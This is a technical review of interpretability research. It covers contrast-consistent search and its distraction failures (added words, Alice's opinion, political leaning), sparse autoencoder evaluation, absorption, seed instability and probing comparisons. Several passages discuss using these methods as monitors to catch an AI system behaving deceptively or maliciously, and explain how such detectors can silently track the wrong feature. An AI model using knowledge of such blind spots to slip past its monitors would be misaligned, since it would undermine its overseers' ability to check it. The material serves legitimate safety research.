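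A real probe never outputs exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. For any trained probe and any set of questions, replacing each output $p$ on those questions with $1 - p$ leaves the loss unchanged. For example, a pair with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 then has outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, and its loss is 0.01 either way. Flipping the outputs on the right questions can therefore turn the probe's answers into any other set of answers without changing the loss.

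The second theorem needs a small correction to the loss. The original confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not near 1, so a pair at 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, while the flipped pair at 0.1 and 0.8 has a loss of 0.02. Farquhar and colleagues made the term symmetric by taking the smallest of $p^+$, $p^-$, $1 - p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, which gives both pairs a loss of 0.02. They also used this version in their experiments.

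The theorems specify a probe's outputs directly. They do not show that a linear function of the activations could produce those outputs, or that training would find that function. If a model doesn't represent whether a question has an even number of letters, no linear probe can use that property to answer new questions. But when an activation has more entries than there are training texts, a linear probe can usually fit any labelling of those texts.

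Roger found overfitting of this sort. On new questions, the loss was sometimes higher than 0.2, the loss of a probe that assigns a probability of 0.4 to every statement. The probes often classified both halves of a pair as true, or both as false. Their accuracy stayed high because they usually assigned a higher probability to the correct half. The CCS researcher who replied to him thought accuracy mattered more than loss, and pointed out that an unsupervised method can always include the questions of interest in its training data.

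Researchers also disagree about how many truth-like features a model has. Burns hoped there would be few, so that a little extra information would be enough to pick out the model's own beliefs. Roger tested this by running CCS repeatedly and requiring each new direction to be perpendicular to all the earlier ones. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over 20 rounds.

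But twenty perpendicular directions can all detect the same feature. Suppose that all true statements lie at $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ and all false ones at $(-1, -1, \dots, -1)$. Each of the perpendicular coordinate axes then separates them perfectly, even though there is only one distinction to find. The CCS researcher thought something similar explained Roger's result. Removing the single difference-of-means direction reduced both CCS and supervised probes to guessing, which supports this explanation. But another commenter built artificial data with two independent predictive dimensions, and removing the difference of means also left nothing for a linear classifier to use, so the evidence doesn't rule out several features. A better test would be whether the twenty probes disagree about particular questions, and Roger's post does not report that.

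### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested what training finds in practice by adding a second yes/no feature to datasets from the original paper. They used the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5-11B, and a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran every method with 50 random seeds and reported all the runs, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss.

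Their simplest experiment appended "Banana" to a random half of the film-review prompts and "Shed" to the rest, using the same word for both prompts in a contrast pair. On Chinchilla, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to 50% for CCS, PCA and k-means. PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in the probe's random starting weights, so those weights determined which feature each run found.

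The outcome depends on the model and the task. On a topic-classification dataset, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the added word, and PCA and k-means still found the answer. The added word also had less effect on the instruction-tuned model.

Real data are unlikely to contain out-of-place words like "banana", so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and each review was followed by either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. In Chinchilla and T5-11B, one mention of her opinion was enough to make the unsupervised methods predict it instead of the review's sentiment. The instruction-tuned model needed several repetitions before the effect was clear.

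In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the question being asked. The prompt contained worked examples in which she identified the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company, which she got wrong on purpose because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the answers Alice would have given, though they performed well on the other texts. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers. This experiment is in principle the most worrying of the three, since no single word reveals the distracting feature, but its result is also the least secure. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce it on three other models, where most CCS probes were accurate.

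Supervised logistic regression worked in all of these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. The unsupervised methods had found a more prominent feature instead.

Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency conditions to exclude features that track stray words, but not features that track the beliefs of people like Alice. A language model is likely to represent what different groups and individuals believe, because that helps it predict what they write. Those beliefs also obey negation, and could obey any further rules of logic that a new method imposes. Burns's proposal to list the truth-like features and choose among them works only if the list is short, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it is.

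### Why doesn't a shared word cancel out?

The Banana experiment is puzzling because both halves of a pair end in the same word. PCA works on the difference between the halves, so the subtraction should remove the word.

Some algebra shows how it can survive. Let $s$ be $+1$ for the half with the answer "positive" and $-1$ for the half with "negative". Let $w$ be $+1$ for "Banana" and $-1$ for "Shed", and let $y$ be $+1$ if the review really is positive and $-1$ otherwise. A half is true when $s$ and $y$ agree, which makes their product $+1$. Now write the activation as

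$$a = sA + wW + yY + syT + swX$$

where $A$, $W$, $Y$ and $T$ are the directions for the answer, the added word, the review's sentiment and truth. The last direction, $X$, represents an interaction between the answer and the added word. Subtracting the "negative" half from the "positive" one gives

$$2A + 2yT + 2wX$$

The directions $W$ and $Y$ cancel. Normalisation removes $2A$, because it is the same for every pair, and leaves $2yT + 2wX$. If $T$ and $X$ are perpendicular, PCA returns the longer one. The added word can therefore lead PCA to the wrong direction only through its interaction with the answer.

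This interaction arises whenever the gap between "positive" and "negative" points in a slightly different direction after "Banana" ($A + X$) than after "Shed" ($A - X$), whether or not the interaction corresponds to an ordinary concept. Laurito and colleagues, who give a similar derivation, cite evidence that language models encode the exclusive-or of arbitrary pairs of features, which would produce such an interaction.

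The interaction $sw$ is $+1$ exactly when the answer agrees with Alice's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have tracked only whether the same word occurred twice, not Alice's beliefs. Everyone in the prompt copies Alice, so knowing whether an answer matches hers helps predict the text.

### Normalising within clusters

A possible fix also follows from the algebra. Averaging the two halves of a pair, instead of subtracting them, leaves $wW + yY$, which contains the added word but not the answer, truth or the interaction. Laurito and colleagues cluster the pairs by these averages, using an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters, and then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each cluster. If one cluster contains the "Banana" pairs and another the "Shed" pairs, $w$ is constant within each, so subtracting the cluster averages removes $2wX$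 along with $2A$, leaving only $2yT$.

They tested this on Mistral-7B with random words added, with Alice's stated opinion, and with three prompts for a dataset of common claims. One prompt was just a question about whether an answer was true. A "literal" prompt added an instruction to avoid common myths, and a "professor" prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. The table gives each method's average accuracy.

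| Test | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Claims, literal prompt | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Claims, professor prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

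Clustering helped a lot on the prompts with random words, but on the prompts with Alice's opinion it helped CCS and not PCA. Alice's opinion also affected Mistral differently than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. For most of the ordinary CCS probes, accuracy on the true labels fell to chance, but only a few had learned to predict her opinion.

The rows for the claims show results where nobody had inserted a distracting feature. A supervised probe did equally well with all three prompts, so the answers were equally available to a linear method with labels. PCA gained 13 percentage points from a change of wording, but someone without labels could not have known which wording to choose. Clustering made no real difference here.

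Clustering could do harm if it groups reviews by sentiment instead of by the added word. Then $y$ is constant within each cluster, so normalisation removes $2yT$ and leaves the distraction $2wX$ in place. Laurito and colleagues assume that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer, which they say seems to hold in practice but may need further study. This assumption could easily fail for film reviews, because both halves of a pair contain the entire review.

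### Tests closer to real use

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) make the most demanding comparison so far of label-free methods. They argue that earlier datasets made these methods look better than they are because no feature was more prominent than truth, the training data contained equal numbers of true and false examples, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages and tested two pretrained models not tuned for chat, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

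Besides CCS and PCA, the researchers tried easy-to-hard generalisation, which trains a supervised probe on easy questions that people can label reliably and applies it to hard ones. The easy data here were statements that one number is larger than another. They also tried prompting methods, including one that labels examples with the model's own answers, puts these labels into the next prompt, and repeats. The purely unsupervised probes all depended partly on labels, because the researchers fixed each probe's sign by its AUROC and chose the layer where CCS worked best on unmodified maths problems.

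To test the effect of distracting features, Canavan and colleagues used grade-school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model. When they retried cluster normalisation on the professor problems, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

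Two further datasets contained natural distractions. One consisted of political statements labeled for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched political leaning better than accuracy. The other consisted of comments on news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the answers of every method except repeated prompting matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Easy-to-hard probes failed in the same way, although their training labels concerned only the sizes of numbers.

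A concept can also be too obscure for a label-free search to find. Wen and colleagues' method searches for labels that are consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. They built a task that they expected to be impossible for this method. It had to pick the "better" poem in each pair, where "better" meant that the poem mentioned the sun. The method failed because nothing in a model's general idea of a good poem favors mentioning the sun.

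To test unbalanced data, Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training set. If every solution is correct, $y$ is the same for all pairs, and by the algebra above, normalisation should remove the truth direction along with the difference between "True" and "False". CCS and PCA did perform much worse. The same should happen if every solution is incorrect, but both methods then did as well as on balanced data, or better. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. It suggests that the simple sum of directions omits something about how the model represents correct and incorrect solutions.

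The results were worse on a task closer to a real safety problem, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.75 except the easy-to-hard probe, which doesn't use those sequences for training. It scored 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS with balanced data had scored 0.75. Some of the 0.87 may come from recognising a weaker model's style, since that model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

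The final challenge mixed maths problems with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues pooled equal shares of both and measured how much of the total variance came from the spread of the maths scores. This share would be 50% if the two sets of scores had identical distributions, and close to 100% if the political scores stayed near the middle. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that ranked the maths solutions with an AUROC above 0.8.

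The methods produced these low figures for different reasons. CCS largely separated maths from politics. The test may be partly at fault, since a real set of questions would rarely divide so neatly. The repeated prompting classified all the liberal answers as correct, as Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the same study.

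Canavan and colleagues also tested two ways to make the search more robust. The first added the CCS loss on the hard questions to a supervised loss on the easy ones, in the hope that the unlabelled data would reveal the salient features and the labels would exclude the wrong ones. The second combined 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, in case truth was a salient feature but not the most salient one. Some of these ensembles weighted each member by its AUROC on the easy questions. Others used no labels and reversed the sign of any probe that disagreed with the rest of the ensemble on at least half of the examples.

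Ensembles of principal components were the only methods that favoured accuracy over political leaning on the political statements, but they did not do so on the news comments. The new methods sometimes helped, but no method performed reliably on any of the three challenges. The study did not include methods that fine-tune the model, and Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so other methods or newer models might do better.

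Canavan and colleagues could detect these failures because they had correct labels for their test questions. Someone using such a method to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice would have no labels, so they couldn't tell a probe for truth from a probe for political leaning or a professor's opinion. Canavan and colleagues recommend developing new methods on datasets that deliberately include these problems, but a method that passes could still fail on a real task because of a distraction that nobody thought to include.

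## What does a sparse autoencoder recover?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to split each activation into all the concepts it contains. It uses ordinary activations and needs no contrast pairs, unlike contrast-consistent search, which looks for a single concept and requires someone to specify in advance how that concept should behave.

SAEs usually have many more latents than an activation has entries because networks are thought to represent more concepts than their activations have dimensions, a hypothesis called superposition. A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a collection of artificial activations for testing SAEs, fits 16,384 directions into 768 dimensions. On average, a direction's absolute cosine similarity with its closest neighbour is only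 about 0.15.

If a concept is present with strength 1, projecting the activation onto such a neighbour's direction gives a false score of 0.15. That error is tolerable when few concepts are active, but the errors add up when many are, so superposition depends on sparsity. Superposition would also explain why single entries of an activation often respond to several unrelated concepts.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

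An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list $z$ of latent strengths, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximate activation $\hat a$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ makes all the strengths nonnegative and many of them zero. Each latent has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, the direction used to compute its strength from the activation, and a column in $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. These directions can differ, and "a latent's direction" usually means the decoder column.

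In the standard version, training minimises

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

where $\|z\|_1$ is the sum of the strengths. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. Without the second term, an SAE with enough latents could simply copy its input. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths for each activation. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so one activation can use more latents than another. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent.

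The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation.

### Names come afterwards

Training produces a numbered list of directions, often tens of thousands, and a language model usually names them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) followed a typical procedure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They collected up to 15 text sequences that activated a latent most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini received the description and 100 new sequences, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The latent's interpretability score is the accuracy of these predictions, and guessing would give 0.5.

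The SAE learned its directions without human concepts, but the naming model describes every latent in human words, even if no good description exists. The score is also lenient, because the sequences that don't activate the latent are random. If a latent responds only to tennis, the description "sport" would score well despite being much too broad, because few random sequences are about sport.

An SAE can get a good score even on an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that the latents were about as interpretable as those from trained models. A plausible reason is that even a random network gives similar activations to similar words, so a latent can track a word or phrase in the input without revealing anything the network has learned.

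### A test with known answers

Nobody has a list of the concepts in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first built artificial activations from a known list. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the "true features" and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents each and about 20 active at a time, so a perfect SAE could have matched the true features one for one.

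In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any of its latents. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a type explained below) did about as badly.

The second version used more realistic frequencies, from about 6% of activations for the most common features to about three in a million for the rarest. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. Explained variance therefore didn't reflect the large difference in recovery. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, which helps explain how the reconstructions could be so good.

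The test is harsh in that 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions, which makes it hard for a simple encoder to tell which ones are active. Interference gives an absent feature a typical score of about 0.5, while a present one contributes about 1, and dozens of absent features will outscore a typical present one. TopK's success in the first version shows that the directions were recoverable anyway. An SAE with 160 active latents in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, is much less crowded, and nobody knows how crowded real activations are. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about how many concepts an SAE finds in a language model.

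### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared SAEs trained normally on real activations with three kinds of SAE whose training was restricted. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions stayed at their random initial values. In the soft-frozen-decoder SAE, the decoder directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder directions stayed random, and training changed only the thresholds and the decoder.

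Besides interpretability, the sparse autoencoders were tested on sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing selects the latent whose average strength differs most between examples with and without a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, and trains a probe on that latent alone. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing copies some latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Its score averages success at changing the intended fact and at leaving the others unchanged.

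The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is an average over three runs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
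| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On interpretability, the paper's headline comparison is 0.87 for a frozen version and 0.90 for a trained SAE.

A partly random dictionary can score nearly as well on these tests as a fully trained one. This undermines the common argument that an SAE with good scores must have found the network's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing result to the dictionary's size, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

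Over two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better than the random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance. The frozen decoder came closest to the trained SAE on probing but did much worse on editing. The soft-frozen decoder came closest on editing, where it matched the trained SAE, but did worse on probing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

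The baselines are also only partly random. The directions in the table's frozen decoder came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they contained some information about those activations from the start. A soft-frozen direction can move a long way toward a concept within its limit. If $r$ is its random starting direction and $f$ is a concept direction perpendicular to it, then $0.8r + 0.6f$ is allowed and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces that similarity to 0.31. The scores fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 on probing and from 0.73 to 0.68 on editing, so this freedom to move does not explain most of the result.

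A more serious limitation is that both decoder baselines have a fully trainable encoder. Interpretability and probing depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the frozen-encoder baseline is the stricter control for these two tests. It did worse on both, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

The editing score also has a weakness, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. It gets no credit for changing the intended fact and full credit for leaving the others alone. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE had zero explained variance and probing at chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar editing scores on that model are therefore very weak evidence that frozen and trained SAEs work equally well.

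Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured how much such scores vary when only the evaluation's random seed changes. For probing with one latent on five datasets, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller than that, although averaging over three runs lowers the threshold. With five latents, the threshold was 0.012, well below the gap of 0.05 in the table. These thresholds cover only noise in the evaluation, not differences between training runs.

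Chanin also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations with known features. Probing accuracy with one latent had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99, while their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore help rank SAEs that differ a lot, but an SAE can score almost perfectly even when its directions match the true ones poorly.

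### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also recover real concepts without having a latent for the one a person wants. One cause is feature splitting, where a small SAE might have one latent for sport, while a larger one has separate latents for tennis, football and athletics. Each of these can reconstruct the relevant activations more accurately than the general latent. If the general latent disappears, anyone who wants to detect sport has to find all the specific latents and combine them.

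Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there may be a fixed set of concepts for SAEs to find, although many researchers had concluded from splitting that there is not. Their theory predicts that if such a set exists and the SAEs have the right sparsity, larger SAEs will keep the most common concepts and add rarer ones. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. In SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had a match in every larger SAE. Some general concepts disappeared in larger SAEs and returned in still larger ones, as the theory predicts. It is unclear whether the same would happen in the middle layers of a chat model.

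Absorption is harder to notice. The general latent survives but stops responding to some of its cases, as in the earlier dictionary with one entry for Chihuahuas and another for all other dogs. Let $d$ be the direction for "dog" and $g$ the direction for whatever is special about Chihuahuas, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. A text about a Chihuahua has the activation $d + g$. An SAE can rebuild it with two latents of strength 1 each, or with a single latent along $(d+g)/\sqrt2$ of strength $\sqrt2$:

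$$d + g = 1\cdot d + 1\cdot g = \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{d+g}{\sqrt2}$$

Both reconstructions are exact, but the first has a sparsity penalty of 2 and the second about 1.41. In a TopK SAE, the second also lets another latent be active. Training therefore favours a "Chihuahua" latent that includes the "dog" direction, so the "dog" latent stays at zero for Chihuahuas.

A naming model shown only the strongest examples would still label the general latent "dogs". A detector based on this latent would work on most dogs but miss every Chihuahua, and users could not tell this from the label. The same problem could affect a latent for something more important, such as deception, if a common kind of deception had its own latent.

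Matryoshka SAEs are a proposed remedy for both problems. They order their latents, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors for several nested sets of them:

$$\sum_{m \in M} \|a - \hat a_m\|^2$$

Here $\hat a_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents only. Suppose "dog" is among the first 1,000 latents and "Chihuahua" is not. The first 1,000 must then reconstruct activations for Chihuahuas as well as they can without the later latents, so the "dog" latent has to respond to Chihuahuas too. General concepts tend to appear among the earlier latents and more specific ones among the later latents.

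The evidence on whether this improves recovery is mixed. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five types of SAE on their artificial activations, which include hierarchies like this one. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, despite poor reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues used the same activations and found that Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest recovery of four types. The average similarity between a true direction and the closest latent was 0.31 to 0.38 for Matryoshka and 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. The two comparisons used different measures and training set-ups, and the first did not include TopK. But both included BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which did worse than Matryoshka in the first comparison and better in the second. At least on artificial data, the benefit seems to depend on details of training.

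### Different seeds, different dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can have different latents because they started from different random weights. For example, an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the plane containing the circle of weekdays, because latent strengths cannot be negative. One run might place them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both sets cover the plane, but the closest directions from the two runs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5.

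Studies usually count a latent in one SAE as shared with another SAE if the other has a direction whose similarity to it is at least 0.7. By this standard, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama-3-8B. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between.

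The unstable latents seem to matter less. They were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues chose this ratio to offset the difference in how often the latents are active.

They also found that the unstable latents from different runs occupy similar subspaces, as in the weekday example. But the real subspaces are much larger than a plane, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768 (59 to 65%). Overlap between such large subspaces is less surprising, and it does not identify which directions within them are concepts.

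To make a dictionary more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The method requires training several SAEs, and agreement between runs still doesn't prove that a latent matches a concept in the network, because all the runs share a training objective and could produce the same error.

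Comparing SAEs trained from different seeds can also reveal insufficient training. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with little computation. Their reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the similarity between their directions across seeds was within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in several models, the latents that mattered most to the model were less likely than others to reappear in another training run of the SAE. They ranked latents by how much worse the model predicted text when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

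They traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries at a few tokens. These values make one direction, the first principal component, account for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. An SAE has to rebuild this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways. Suppose it needs to produce $(10, 0)$. It could use one latent along $(1, 0)$ with strength 10, or two latents along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with strength 8.33, because their second components cancel.

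Training a TopK SAE doesn't favour the single latent unless the extra place is needed for another latent, so different runs learn different combinations. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which disturbs the model and makes the removed latent look important. A penalty on strengths favours the single latent because its strength is 10, while the strengths of the two latents add up to 16.7. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the share of the top 50 latents found in another run rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

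Massive activations also make explained variance misleading, because they can concentrate most of the variance in one direction. If that direction holds 97% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can miss a third of the remaining variance and still explain 99% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, one set of SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

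Their main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, and the error outside the dominant direction fell by up to 34%. For an existing SAE, excluding from the importance ranking any latents even slightly aligned with that direction had a similar effect on reproducibility.

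The problem does not affect every SAE. In two Gemma models, where the dominant direction held less of the variance, the top latents were highly reproducible even without the remedy, and some publicly released SAEs largely avoid the misleading variance figures by normalising activations first. The remedy also does little to make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible. Even with it, only 44 to 68% of all latents reappeared in another run, so massive activations explain the instability at the top of the ranking but not most of the disagreement between seeds.

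### Clustering differences instead

An SAE learns its directions by reconstructing activations, and several of the problems above arise because it can do this well without finding the right concepts. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) don't use reconstruction in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*. They pair the examples in a dataset at random, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and cluster the differences with k-means. The centre of each cluster becomes a concept direction. If many pairs differ in the same way, such as one painting being abstract and the other not, their differences should point in similar directions and form a cluster.

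The method resembles the difference of means on contrast pairs, except that nobody chooses the contrast. Some differences have scores near zero on most examples and very large scores on a few. Ordinary k-means would create many redundant clusters for them, so Cornet and colleagues use the skewness of the scores to give these differences less weight. The number of clusters is the only setting a person has to choose.

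Researchers compared clustering with six types of SAE and independent component analysis on image, text and audio models, using 874 labelled attributes such as the artist of a painting or a word's part of speech. For each attribute, they trained a one-variable probe on each direction and kept the lowest loss. Clustering had the lowest loss on 13 of 20 tasks, and its average rank was 1.65, compared with 2.65 for TopK SAEs, the next best. On ImageNet pictures with the vision model DINOv2, its loss was 0.0055, compared with 0.0096 for TopK and 0.0044 for a supervised method. Clustering's directions were also more consistent across random seeds than TopK's in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

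The method barely beat guessing when it used DeBERTa, a text model, to separate positive from negative film reviews. Its loss was 0.685, compared with 0.693 for guessing on balanced data, and no unsupervised method did much better than guessing. The models were fairly small, and the tests used only their last layers.

The test also selects the best of 6,144 directions for each attribute, so a large dictionary could benefit from chance matches, as in Korznikov and colleagues' probing results. The main comparison doesn't include a random dictionary of the same size. A baseline of random differences without clustering would help separate the effect of clustering from the effect of having thousands of directions to choose from.

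## Is a supervised probe or an unsupervised direction better, and for which job?

Cornet and colleagues compared clustering with SAEs by using labels to pick the best of thousands of directions for each attribute. Anyone with such labels can also train a probe on the activations. So for a concept people can already label, a dictionary learned without labels is worth having only if it improves on that probe.

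A probe trained on SAE latents could plausibly do better than one trained on raw activations. A linear probe on raw activations has one weight for each entry of the activation, often several thousand, so many combinations of weights can fit a few dozen labelled examples. If the SAE already has a latent for the concept, the labels are needed only to identify that latent and set a cut-off. The benefit should be greatest when labels are scarce or partly wrong, or when the probe has to work on texts unlike its training texts (distribution shift).

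### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this idea on 113 yes/no tasks, such as judging whether a headline ran on the front page, a place is in Manhattan or a sentence is grammatical. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and took the last token's activation at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. They also passed these activations through SAEs with 16,000 to one million latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

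The SAE probes were sparse, like those in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, but used 16 or 128 latents instead of one or five. The baselines used the activations directly: logistic regression with and without PCA beforehand, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improve results when added to the set of methods a person can choose from, which they call a "quiver of arrows". They trained every method in the set, kept the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (labelled examples held back from training), and scored it on the test data. They did this once with only the five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added, and compared the two test scores. Comparing an ordinary probe with whichever SAE probe had the best test score on each task would be misleading, because SAE probes come in many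 variants and, with enough of them, one will score well by luck.

Suppose someone picks the method with the highest validation score, and the best ordinary method scores 0.90 on validation and 0.89 on the test. Adding an SAE probe that scores 0.88 on validation changes nothing. If the probe scores 0.91 on validation but 0.87 on the test, they switch to it and lose 0.02 on the test. An extra method can therefore do harm if its validation score overstates its test performance.

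With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any setting. The smallest training sets test the selection procedure only weakly, because most methods had perfect validation scores there and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probe. As a result, the person in the example mostly used SAE probes when labels were scarcest, and still gained nothing on average.

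The quiver doesn't work if the validation data are misleading, so Kantamneni and colleagues compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe under wrong labels and distribution shift. For wrong labels, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. For distribution shift, they used eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations or texts with names spelled differently. The SAE probe did better on some datasets, but logistic regression was better on average in both tests. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, which left out the shifted datasets, also found no advantage for SAE probes.

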